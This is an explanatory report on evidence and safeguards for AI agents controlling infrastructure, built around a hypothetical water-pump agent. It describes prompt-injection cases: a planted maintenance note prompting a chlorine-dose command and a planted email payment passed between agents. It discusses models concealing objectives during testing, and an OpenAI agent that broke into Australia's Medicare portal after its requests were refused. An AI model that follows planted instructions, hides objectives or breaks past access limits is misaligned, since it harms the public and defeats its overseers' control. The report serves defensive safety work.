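Least privilege is the principle that a system should have only the access its task requires. Surapani and colleagues apply it to the tools an agent can see, the values it can pass to each tool, the data it gets back and the authority it can give to other agents. Limiting which tools the agent can see isn't enough on its own. If the company gave the pump agent one general tool for sending plant commands, the agent could use it for dosing as well as pumping.

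An agent's permissions can also become dangerous over time. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a fictional procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. Its owner checks the permissions only once, when the agent goes into service. Later, an attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because the actions appear under the name of a trusted agent. The agencies advise checking permissions each time an agent acts and preventing agents from changing their own privileges.

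Short-lived credentials limit the damage if someone steals one. A thief could use the pump agent's credential for an hour at most. But if the duty controller takes over the pumps at 2.20 am, a credential issued at 2 am still works for another 40 minutes, so the company also needs a way to cancel it immediately.

When one agent passes work to another, it should never pass on more authority than it has. Surapani and colleagues show what can go wrong without this rule. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one email contains a planted request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent, but not the restriction that the user had authorised only reading. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the payment goes through. Under this rule, the finance agent would have received permission only to read invoices.

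This is one of seven requirements that the review proposes. For the pump agent, they would mean:

1. Attribution: staff can trace every command to the agent that sent it and the people who authorised it.
2. Explicit delegation: the company writes down which equipment, actions and times the agent's authority covers.
3. Shrinking authority: if the agent asks another agent to forecast demand, that agent can read the demand data but cannot command the pumps.
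4. Limits on combining information: the company restricts what the agent can infer from several sources together. Customers' addresses and hourly meter readings, for example, could reveal which homes are empty.
5. Time limits: authority ends when the task ends or someone withdraws it, even if the credential has not expired.
6. Enforcement at the moment of action: software independent of the model can stop each command.
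7. Protected records: the agent cannot alter the log of what it did.

Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that fully meets the fourth requirement. They consider attribution and enforcement essential for a single agent with fixed tools inside one organisation, and protected records important for compliance. The pump agent works in roughly this setting, where the other four requirements are less urgent. They become critical when agents from several organisations pass work to one another.

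### Human approval needs its own evidence

The five countries' agencies recommend human approval where mistakes could do serious harm, such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But people who approve commands also make mistakes, and the operator needs evidence of how often they do.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced one request for permission with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product and was announcing that this check would become the default. The testers also worked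 in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so staff in a control room might do better.

The results also suggest that adding a person behind an automated check gives little extra protection. The check missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Together, the check and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the commands the check missed, so a safety case that multiplied the two miss rates would overstate the protection.

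Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In the experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts looked at tissue images and estimated whether the share of tumour cells was above or below 25%, then saw an AI system's advice. They switched to the AI's side of the threshold in 67 of 560 assessments, correcting a mistake in 29 and abandoning a right answer in 38 (about 7% of all assessments). Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them larger.

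People's backgrounds may also affect how prone they are to automation bias. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 9.0% of answers from the general public showed this bias, compared with 3.9% from cadets at the US Military Academy. Training may explain part of the difference, but cadets differ from the public in other ways. The experiment measured only whether people followed wrong advice, but a controller may also miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

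Whether approval works at the pumping station depends partly on time and workload. The safe default gives the controller time to think, but the company should still measure how quickly staff respond at night. If every hourly command needed approval, controllers would face 24 requests a day and might soon approve them by habit. They would face fewer than two a week if only commands outside the limits needed approval and these made up one in 100. Controllers might also examine a pumping plan for the whole night more carefully than a series of hourly commands. Anthropic's users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed, although they may have rejected many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

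Controllers also need information and skills. Surapani and colleagues recommend that an approval request show the action, the equipment, the values, the sources that influenced it and the alternatives. "Keep both pumps running: level will reach 98% by 5 am" is much more useful than "Allow this command?" *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases where the AI is known to be wrong. Controllers should practise running the station by hand, or they may be unable to take over when they refuse a command.

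Finally, controllers need the power to refuse. Managers who judge controllers by how much electricity they save give them a reason to approve risky commands. Refusing should also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A controller who can approve a command with one click but has to write a report after each refusal also faces extra effort.

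### Bounded deployment and its costs

Thapa and colleagues use the term bounded deployment for deliberately limiting an AI system's authority, its connections and the damage it could do. They recommend it as the default for infrastructure actions that are high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible. Their main argument is that a controller with the authority to overrule an agent may have too little time or understanding to do so, especially if the agent works faster than people can follow. The enforcement layer can check every command at the agent's speed.

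This argument is persuasive, but it rests on a synthesis of the literature rather than a comparison of accident rates with and without limits. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies warn in their guidance on operational technology that when AI controls equipment directly, problems can escalate before staff notice. The five-country guidance on agents goes further and advises using them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The water company would have to argue that its limits make pump scheduling low-risk, and an assessor could reasonably disagree.

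Limits reduce what the company gains from the agent. Suppose that raising the upper limit from 90% to 95% would let it pump another 500 cubic metres of water on cheap electricity each night. If this used 100 kilowatt-hours, each 15p cheaper than in the daytime, the company would save about £5,500 a year. But with both pumps running at night, the time from reaching the limit to overflowing would fall from 50 minutes to 25. If the safety case gives both figures, an assessor can judge whether the saving is worth the lost time.

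Approvals also take time. Among Anthropic's business customers, users of the automated check completed about 25% more code changes than non-users, though more productive users may have been more likely to adopt it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Badly written limits can also create hazards. During a large fire, demand might lower the reservoir below 40% even with both pumps running. Every command would then break the limit and need approval, just when the controller was busiest. The company could avoid this by having the enforcement layer accept whichever command keeps the level closest to its limits and alert the controller.

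The company can also extend the agent's authority in stages, as the five countries' agencies recommend. At first, the agent might only suggest schedules for staff to enter. It could then control one pump between 50% and 80%, and later both pumps between 40% and 90%. The company should decide in advance what results would justify each extension and what failures would reverse it, because staff may be reluctant to give up savings they have come to rely on.

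## Gathering evidence that the system behaves as claimed

The water company has to show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the commands reaching its plant could cause low pressure, an overflow or a pressure surge. That requires evidence about very rare errors, whereas the claim that the agent cannot reach the chlorine dosing equipment needs little more than an inspection of the network. Evidence that settles one claim may add almost nothing to another, so the company should decide what each claim needs before it starts collecting evidence.

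### Matching evidence to claims

Lee and colleagues sort the evidence in safety cases for AI into seven kinds. At the pumping station, they might look like this:

| Kind of evidence | Example | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Engineers plant false instructions in maintenance notes | The agent resisted these attempts, or failed to | Attempts that nobody thought of |
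| Comparative trials | The agent and the old timetable run in randomly chosen weeks | The agent controls the water level at least as well as the timetable did | Whether the timetable was safe |
| Simulation and risk models | The agent runs a simulated reservoir for 30,000 hours | A failure rate, if the simulation is accurate | Whether it is accurate |
| Expert judgement | Experienced engineers review the list of hazards | The list includes the hazards known in the industry | How often a rare failure will happen |
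| Formal proof | A proof that the enforcement layer passes no command that breaks the limits | The rule holds for every input in the mathematical model | Whether the model matches the station |
| Field data | Logs from a year of operation | How the system performed that year | Conditions that did not occur, and later versions of the model |
| Study of the model's internals | A detector for signs of deception in the model's internal activity | A particular pattern is present or absent | Whether the pattern means what researchers think |

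Many of the safety cases that Lee and colleagues reviewed do not specify how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. A test's answer key deserves the same scrutiny as other evidence. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of expert-level questions for AI, and found that 16 of the official answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A benefits office that tests its assistant against past decisions has a similar problem, because some of those decisions were wrong and an assistant that repeated them would be marked correct.

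Expert judgement is most useful for finding hazards and judging how serious they are. It is a poor basis for a claim about one command in 10,000, because few engineers have watched enough commands to have an informed opinion. Experts' interests can also affect their judgement. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked the field's needs with help from more than 20 leaders and specialists, and placed formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Some of the report's authors work for companies that sell services it recommends. They disclosed this, and independent reviewers checked whether it had influenced the recommendations. An operator should ask its own experts for the same disclosure, especially if the supplier pays them.

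Field data come from real use, so assessors don't need to ask whether a test resembles it. But the data arrive late, and often nobody has planned to collect them. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States. The documents for only 62 (9%) included a study designed to follow the device's performance after release.

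### How many trials without a failure?

Suppose each command has the same chance, p, of being hazardous, whatever happened with the others. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The company wants n to be large enough that a system with a failure rate of p would have only a 5% chance of a perfect record. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives:

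n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, the company needs 2,995 trials without a failure, or about four months of hourly commands. For its actual criterion of one in 10,000, it needs 29,956 trials, or 3.4 years. If the system failed once, the company would need about 47,400 trials in total, or 5.4 years.

The test can also reject systems that meet the criterion. If the true failure rate were one in 20,000, half the permitted level, the system would have only a 22% chance of getting through 29,956 trials without a failure. Even at one in 100,000, it would fail the test about a quarter of the time. The company therefore needs a system much better than the criterion requires to have a good chance of proving that it meets the criterion.

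After a failure, the company may be tempted to make a small change and restart the test. A system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing once, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. An assessor who sees only the successful run would be misled, so the company has to report every run in the safety case.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent, which hourly commands are not. At 4 am the agent receives nearly the same water level, electricity price and demand forecast as it did at 3 am, so if it handles one hour well, it will probably handle the next well. In the extreme case, all 24 commands in a day succeed or fail together. Each day then counts as one trial, and 29,956 trials take 82 years. The testing time needed is therefore between 3.4 and 82 years, and the company has to explain where in that range its system falls.

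Engineers of more dangerous systems reached the limits of this approach long ago. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of the reliability critical systems need. By the same formula, showing this would take about 340,000 years of trouble-free operation. Aircraft engineers rely instead on knowing how their systems work. Bloomfield and Rushby think that without that knowledge, random testing and simulated attacks give very low confidence.

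### What simulation can replace

In a simulator, the agent can make 29,956 decisions about a reservoir in days, so engineers don't have to wait for it to make that many in real operation. They can also simulate a burst main or a jammed gauge without any risk of flooding.

Engineers can also use a simulator to make rare conditions common. Suppose a burst main affects one hour in 1,000. In 3.4 years of real operation, the agent would meet about 30 such hours, too few to reveal much. In a simulator, the engineers could give it 3,000. If it sent a hazardous command in 2% of those, burst mains alone would cause one hazardous command every 50,000 hours, a fifth of the permitted rate. This calculation depends on the one-in-1,000 figure, which has to come from the company's records of real bursts.

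Simulated trials can't show that the simulator is accurate, but the company can test it by running it on last year's pump settings and demand and comparing the predicted water levels with the recorded ones, particularly on unusual days. The company should also check what the simulator shares with the system under test. If engineers use the same demand model in the simulator and the enforcement layer, the layer's forecasts will always be correct in simulation, and thousands of trials will never reveal what happens when demand is lower than expected.

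Running the agent on live data without carrying out its commands can close some of the gap. This exposes it to real gauges and maintenance notes. But the old timetable still controls the pumps, so the agent never encounters the effects of its own earlier decisions.

People are hard to simulate because they behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes an experiment in which radiologists read 758 breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer. Without AI, they found 81% of the cancers. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, radiologists had found 61% of the cancers in the same images. The experiment also produced many more false alarms. Radiologists correctly cleared 67% of the healthy images, compared with 98% in ordinary screening.

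Control-room staff who expect trouble in a drill may likewise catch bad commands that they would approve on a quiet night. The company would learn more by occasionally inserting a bad command into a normal shift, with the enforcement layer set to block it if the controller approves it.

### A strong comparative trial

When an AI system takes over existing work, the operator can compare it directly with the procedure it replaces. A Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), is a good example of such a comparison. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every X-ray. In the other, AI software decided whether one or two radiologists would read each X-ray and helped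 them look for cancers.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. Under the trial's plan, the AI procedure would count as no worse than the standard one only if the researchers could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard procedure |
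|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below the limit of 1.20, so the AI procedure passed. The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, since the data are also compatible with an 18% increase. The higher share of cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

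The evidence is strong partly because the researchers counted interval cancers, although they had to wait years to do so. Interval cancers are a better measure of the harm that screening is meant to prevent than the number of cancers found. An earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, which *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. Finding more cancers is not necessarily an improvement, because some would never have made the woman ill.

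The trial also shows how much data is needed to measure a rare harm. Each group had about 53,000 women, but there were only about 82 interval cancers in one and 93 in the other. The result supports a claim about the whole procedure, including the radiologists, in a screening programme like Sweden's, so a hospital that used the same software without a radiologist could not rely on that result.

A water company could borrow the design by choosing at random each week whether the agent or the old timetable runs the pumps. Overflows are far too rare to compare, so the company would have to measure something more frequent, such as the hours the reservoir spends outside its limits. It should fix the margin before the first week. The comparison would still miss some effects. If the agent started the pumps in a way that gradually weakened the main, the pipe might burst in a week when the timetable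 was running them.

### What an enforcement layer adds

Suppose the agent proposes a hazardous command once in 1,000 commands, and the enforcement layer misses 1% of those. If the two fail independently, a hazardous command reaches the pumps once in 100,000 commands, a tenth of the rate the criterion allows.

Now suppose 10% of the agent's errors have a cause that also defeats the layer. The layer misses all of those and 1% of the remaining 90%, so it misses 10.9% of the agent's errors. The combined rate is 1.09 in 10,000, and the system fails its criterion.

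| Share of the agent's errors that defeat both | Hazardous commands per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| 1% | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.60 |
| 10% | 1.09 |
| 25% | 2.58 |

Even a 1% overlap doubles the rate, and at about 9% the system stops meeting the criterion. The overlap (left-hand column) therefore matters more than the layer's own miss rate. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that engineers cannot assume separately developed components fail independently. They are confident that such diversity makes systems more reliable, but consider the improvement very difficult to calculate.

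Measuring the overlap takes almost as long as testing the whole system. To show with 95% confidence that the layer misses fewer than 10% of the agent's errors, the company needs to see it block 29 errors in a row. An agent that errs once in 1,000 commands will need about 29,000 commands to make that many. Engineers can write bad commands by hand to speed this up, but the agent's real mistakes may be different.

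The layer is still worth having because engineers can look for shared causes of failure before they occur. They can list everything that both the agent and the layer depend on, such as the level gauge, the demand forecast and the record of which pumps are running. Giving the layer its own gauge, of a different type, removes one of these shared dependences, and an assessor can confirm the change by looking at the wiring.

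Overlap is harder to remove when the checker is another AI model. *CogGym* (2026) compares models' judgements with people's across many psychology experiments. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from competing companies, tended to do well and badly on the same experiments. Buying the checker from a different supplier may therefore protect less than it appears to.

Human checkers may also make mistakes on the same cases as the model. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people and models answered the same 160 reasoning questions. People were wrong 21% of the time overall, but 52% of the time on the questions that the model DeepSeek-R1 got wrong. They had not seen the model's answers, so the overlap arose because the same questions were hard for both. This gives the benefits office another reason to doubt its estimate that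 staff miss only 10% of the assistant's wrong proposals.

### What a proof about the checker establishes

Testing covers only a sample of situations, while a proof covers every situation that fits its assumptions. For example, to enforce the rule that the reservoir must not rise above 90% in the next hour, the enforcement layer reads the gauge, adds 8 percentage points for each pump that would be running and subtracts 4 for night-time demand. A proof can show that the layer blocks every command for which the result exceeds 90%, whatever the gauge reads.

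The checker is so small that the company might get the same assurance by trying every case. If the gauge reports tenths of a percentage point, it has 1,001 possible readings. The two pumps have four possible settings now and four after the command, the number of recent starts can be none, one, or at least two, and the demand forecast might take 201 values. That makes about 9.7 million combinations, which a computer can check in minutes. Checking single decisions would not reveal faults that depend on a sequence of events, such as a restart that erases the count of recent pump starts. Engineers can look for those with model checking, which explores every sequence of events a design allows.

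The proof rests on the same three assumptions as the benefits office's rules, and each could fail at the pumping station:

- The limits may be wrong. If the overflow sits lower than the old drawings show, the layer will faithfully enforce a figure that is too high.
- The readings may be wrong. If the gauge shows 76% when the true level is 80%, the layer expects both pumps to bring the level to 88% and allows the command. The level reaches 92%.
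- Commands may take another route. A maintenance laptop or the supplier's remote support link may be able to start a pump without going through the layer.

Each needs its own evidence, such as a survey of the reservoir, calibration records for the gauge, and an attempt by engineers to reach the pumps through every other connection.

A supplier's claim that its product is "formally verified" may also cover less than a buyer assumes. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Jason Hickey describes directing a small group of AI agents for five weeks to build software and a processor with machine-checked proofs. Hickey never reviewed the proofs, because a small, trusted program accepted or rejected each one. But in the processor design Hickey first submitted for manufacture, only 288 of the 902 state-storing elements came from machine-checked work, and AI agents wrote the rest directly.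 Hickey discloses this, and an operator should ask its supplier for an equally exact account.

Hickey also offers a partial remedy for people who can't read formal logic. The agents write a simpler restatement of what they have proved and prove that the original implies it. The restatement may leave something out, but it can't add a guarantee that doesn't follow from the original. A pump engineer could read it and notice the assumption of a minimum level of demand.

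Changing the physical design can be better than proof or testing. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a nuclear explosion at a civil power station. The argument that the reactor does not contain enough fissile material to explode is much stronger than a calculation that an explosion is very unlikely. At the reservoir, an overflow pipe that can carry away more water than both pumps deliver would prevent a flood whatever the agent did, provided the pipe was clear and led somewhere safe.

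### Where tests of behaviour fall short

A model can score well on single questions and still fail often when it has to be right every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently.

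Much of that drop follows from multiplying probabilities. A model with an independent 97% chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right 89% of the time. At the same rate, it would issue 24 hourly commands without a mistake on fewer than half of all days. Kelly and colleagues chose questions on which a failure would be surprising, so their error rates do not apply directly to pumping. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which should be more worrying for an operator whose system reads camera images than for one whose system reads numbers.

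*EarthRecord* (2026) found the same gap in a more specialised task, answering questions about changes in land seen in satellite images. It ran each question three times. When all three answers had to be right, the six leading models' scores fell by 6.8 percentage points on mapping questions and by 2.4 points on questions whose answers they could compute from recorded data. An operator can find such inconsistency with little effort by repeating its own tests and slightly rewording the inputs.

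Repeating tests does not expose a model that behaves well only during tests. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that no behavioural test can establish that a model has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout testing produces the same results as one that never had it. Leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, as Konrad and colleagues note, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in service.

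Seth and Sankarapu limit their argument to claims that a dangerous hidden property is absent. They accept that tests can show a model has a capability and can set bounds on bias or specified kinds of failure. Supporters of testing point out that regulators of aircraft and medical devices already accept probabilistic evidence. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers understand aircraft failures much better than AI failures, and that physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet. They would revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

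For claims of this kind, Seth and Sankarapu want evidence from the model's internals. In one experiment they cite, a detector reading a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. At that rate it would raise about 88 false alarms a year at the pumping station, which staff could manage. But the researchers had set up the deception themselves, and the detector may miss deception that arises in other ways. An operator that rents its model usually can't run such a detector, because it has no access to the internals. Seth and Sankarapu consider these methods too immature to close the gap alone, and propose voluntary trials of them.

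The best case against making such evidence decisive comes from Konrad and colleagues, though they were not replying directly to Seth and Sankarapu. They argue that society licenses surgeons without a theory of how a surgeon's mind works, relying on examinations, supervised practice, monitoring and the power to withdraw the licence. Each licence covers particular work. They would authorise AI in the same way, for one use at a time. They also cite a clinical study in which a model's internal activity revealed hazards more reliably than its answers did, by 53 percentage points, so finding information inside a model does not ensure that the model will act on it.

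Konrad and colleagues present some of the evidence that weakens the comparison with surgeons. Examiners know from long experience what a surgeon who passes can be trusted to do, but AI ability varies sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment with management consultants, AI improved performance on many tasks, but on one task beyond its abilities, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. This supports authorising one use at a time, but also means that a good result on one task is poor evidence about another. Konrad and colleagues accept that looking inside a model is probably the most direct way to detect a deceptive objective.

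The water company can avoid most of this dispute by claiming that no command outside the limits reaches the pumps, whatever the agent is trying to achieve, rather than that the agent has no hidden objective. It can support this claim with evidence about the enforcement layer, the gauges and the network. A department that uses AI to score bids is less able to do this, because no rule that software could enforce would stop a model from consistently giving one supplier two extra points. After comparing the model's scores with those of its own evaluators, the department should claim only that it found no bias toward any supplier large enough for its sample to detect.

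## Keeping records that an auditor can check

The water company counts its agent's hazardous commands from a log, so the count can't be more reliable than the log. An assessor needs some assurance that nobody at the company deleted hazardous commands from the log before handing it over. An audit record is a protected log of what the system did, on whose authority, and under which version of the specification.

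### What an entry has to answer

With ordinary software, logging which account did what is often enough, because the person who logged in also chose the action. With an agent, as Surapani and colleagues point out, one person may set the task while the model chooses the action and other software holds the credential. So besides the credential used, an auditor has to know whose authority the agent was using, for what task, who passed that authority on, and what limits came with it.

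The planted instruction described earlier, which led the pump agent to try to raise the chlorine dose at 3.10 am, makes a good example. The full entry for the blocked command might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| Which entry is this? | Number 318,204, written at 3.10 am on 12 November |
| Which system acted? | The pump-scheduling agent |
| On whose authority? | The head of operations, through a credential for pump commands at this station, valid from 3 am to 4 am |
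| For what task? | Hourly pump scheduling |
| Which model? | Version 4, as reported by the supplier |
| Which specification? | Version 3.2 |
| What had the agent read? | Water level 76%, both pumps running, the night's electricity prices, the demand forecast, maintenance notes 2316 to 2318 |
| What did it propose? | Raise the chlorine dose from 0.5 to 3 milligrams per litre |
| What did the enforcement layer check? | Permission: failed, because the credential does not cover dosing. Policy and plant state: not checked |
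| What happened? | The layer blocked the command and sent nothing to the plant. Both pumps kept running under the 3 am command |
| Who approved it? | Nobody. The layer requested no approval and alerted the duty controller |

An investigator would probably find the list of inputs most useful. Anyone who opens note 2318 will see the planted instruction and can then look for other notes by the same writer. The layer can't identify which input prompted the request, so it has to record everything the agent received. This works only if the agent gets its data through the layer, which the company should arrange when it designs the connections.

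The specification version lets an auditor judge the decision by the rules in force that night. The records also need to cover allowed commands and data reads. If a benefits assistant opens the claim file of an official's neighbour, the neighbour loses some privacy even though the assistant changes nothing.

### Who should write the log

The enforcement layer is the natural place for logging because it receives every command the agent proposes, including those it blocks. It should write each log entry before it sends the command to the pumps. Otherwise, a crash between the two steps could leave no record of a command that started a pump. But with this order, a full disk would stop every command, and the reservoir might run dry. The specification should therefore require the station to return to its fixed timetable when the log fails.

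The agent could also explain its reasons, but the explanation would be weak evidence because it is more output from the model under investigation. After the chlorine request, the agent might write that recent readings showed too little chlorine in the water. The logged inputs include no chlorine readings, so an auditor could see that the explanation was false. Without those inputs, the explanation would look reasonable. Whoever planted the instruction could have dictated the explanation in the same note. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes a prototype logging system that avoids this problem by treating the agent as untrusted and having a separate program record its actions.

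The agent's account is still worth keeping as a lead for investigators. But even a full and honest account prevents nothing unless somebody has decided what to look for. The financial firm in Kumar and Jha's email case had such a record, and they say such records produce "data, not oversight".

### Making changes detectable

The company's own staff could edit an ordinary log file. A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent this, but lets an outsider detect it. It relies on hashes, which are short codes that a standard function computes from a piece of data. One common function, SHA-256, always produces 32 bytes. Changing a single character of an entry produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write two entries with the same one. The log works in three steps:

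1. The enforcement layer hashes each entry as it writes it.
2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash, called the root, remains. Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle tree.
3. The company sends the root to an outside party, such as a regulator or an auditor, which notes when it arrived.

Suppose the log has eight entries and an auditor wants proof that entry 3 is in it. The company supplies entry 3, the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with the other three hashes in turn, and compares the final hash with the root that the company lodged. If anyone has changed entry 3 since then, the two hashes will not match.

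The proof took three hashes because 8 is 2³, and each doubling of the log adds one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The pumping station would write that many entries in a year at two gauge readings a minute. Zhang measured proofs of 448 bytes, or 14 hashes, for a log of 10,000 entries. A similarly short proof can show that this month's log begins with an unaltered copy of last month's.

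The method is well established, since public logs of website security certificates have the same structure and cover billions of certificates. It is also fast enough for the pumps. Half of the actions in Zhang's tests took less than 1.3 milliseconds, and the agent sends only one command an hour.

Someone with full control of the computer could still change an entry and rebuild the whole tree, and Zhang's prototype has no defence against this. An auditor would notice only by comparing the new tree with a root lodged earlier. If the company lodged its root every midnight, an insider would have nearly 21 hours to rewrite the 3.10 am entry, while lodging it every hour on the hour would cut that to 50 minutes. An insider could also show one version of the log to the regulator and another to an insurer, so the outside parties need to compare the roots they hold.

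A valid proof does not show that an entry was true when the logging layer wrote it. If the gauge was wrong, the log preserves the wrong figure. The recorded model version may also be wrong, because it comes from the supplier, which might have changed the model without saying so.

The proof also doesn't show that the layer logged every action. Numbering the entries reveals a missing one, but if somebody starts a pump from a maintenance laptop, that start never gets a number. The company can look for such gaps by comparing the log with a record from another source. A large pump draws enough power to show up on the station's electricity meter, so if the meter shows 412 starts in a month and the log has 409, the company needs to explain the other three.

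### Who holds the log, for how long, and who may read it

The company that supplied the agent should not be the only holder of its records, because an investigation may have to determine whether that company's product was at fault. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, argues that governments need to hold records themselves, in a form that an auditor can verify without relying on the supplier. McMullen runs a company that sells security infrastructure for AI agents, but the argument is sound and applies to operators too. The root goes to an outside party so that an assessor can check the water company's log without having to trust the company.

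Storage costs are rarely a good reason to delete entries. At one kilobyte each, a million entries take up about a gigabyte. The water company should keep its record of commands for many years. Pressure surges can gradually weaken a main, and after a burst engineers may want to know how often the pumps had started. The company can delete the half-minute gauge readings much sooner.

Privacy limits what a benefits office can keep. A log that contained every payslip and hospital letter its assistant had read would itself be a serious hazard. The office can instead leave the documents in the claim file and put only their hashes in the log. It can then delete a document when the law requires, without changing the tree. But a hash does not hide short, predictable data, because anyone could hash every possible date of birth and see which one matched. The software should therefore add a long random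 number to the data before hashing it, and delete the number along with the document.

After deletion, an auditor can still confirm that nobody altered the entry but can't check whether the assistant misread the payslip. McMullen recommends that systems prove single facts, such as a person's eligibility, without sharing the underlying record. This is enough for routine checks but would not be enough for a tribunal deciding whether the eligibility decision was right, which is one reason for the office's rule of keeping records until the last date for an appeal.

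People should have only the access they need. Claimants need to see the entries about their own cases to challenge a decision. Technicians can maintain the storage without the power to delete anything. Pump logs are sensitive because an attacker could use them to learn when the reservoir is usually close to its limits and which attempts the enforcement layer has blocked. The company can safely publish the roots, since they reveal nothing useful about the entries, and let the regulator's staff read the entries under supervision.

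### Logging duties in Europe and the United Arab Emirates

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Zhang also cites Article 19, which requires keeping the logs for at least six months. An operator could meet these duties with an ordinary file that its administrators can edit, so an assessor could not infer from compliance that the log is intact. Six months may also be too short, because a claimant who learned of a mistake in the seventh month could find that the office had already lawfully deleted the entry that would prove it.

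The United Arab Emirates (UAE) plans to collect such records centrally. In October 2026, the minister for AI, Omar Al Olama, told a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai that the federal government had built a "control tower" to which every federal agency's AI agents must connect. Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services* reports that the control tower logs the agents' actions and reasoning, and that people and AI systems audit them continuously to check that agents stay within their authority. The government has already launched agents for procurement and tax auditing, among other work. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Cabinet approved both a national strategy for such agents and a shared platform, FedAI, for running them.

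With a single log, investigators would not have to ask each ministry for its own, and they could follow a task that passes between agents in different ministries. The strategy also sets a target of running at least 90% of these systems on secure government infrastructure, according to Gulf News' *UAE's next AI leap*, which would reduce dependence on suppliers' records. But the government would then run the agents, hold their records and audit them. Depositing the roots with a court or a foreign auditor would let outsiders check that nobody had rewritten the log. The logged reasoning deserves the same caution as any model's account of itself, and the AI auditors may miss the same mistakes as the agents they audit.

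### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website of Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. This may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent did not belong to the government. The *Terms of Reference* for the official review, written by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), describe it as a non-public OpenAI model carrying out an internet research task.

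To test how well the agent could find public information, OpenAI asked it how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, then turned to Medicare's statistics portal. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password.

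Ministers later gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct most of the following timeline, in Australian time:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent breaks into the portal |
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, and OpenAI starts to review its models' past activity |
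| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the Medicare breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability |
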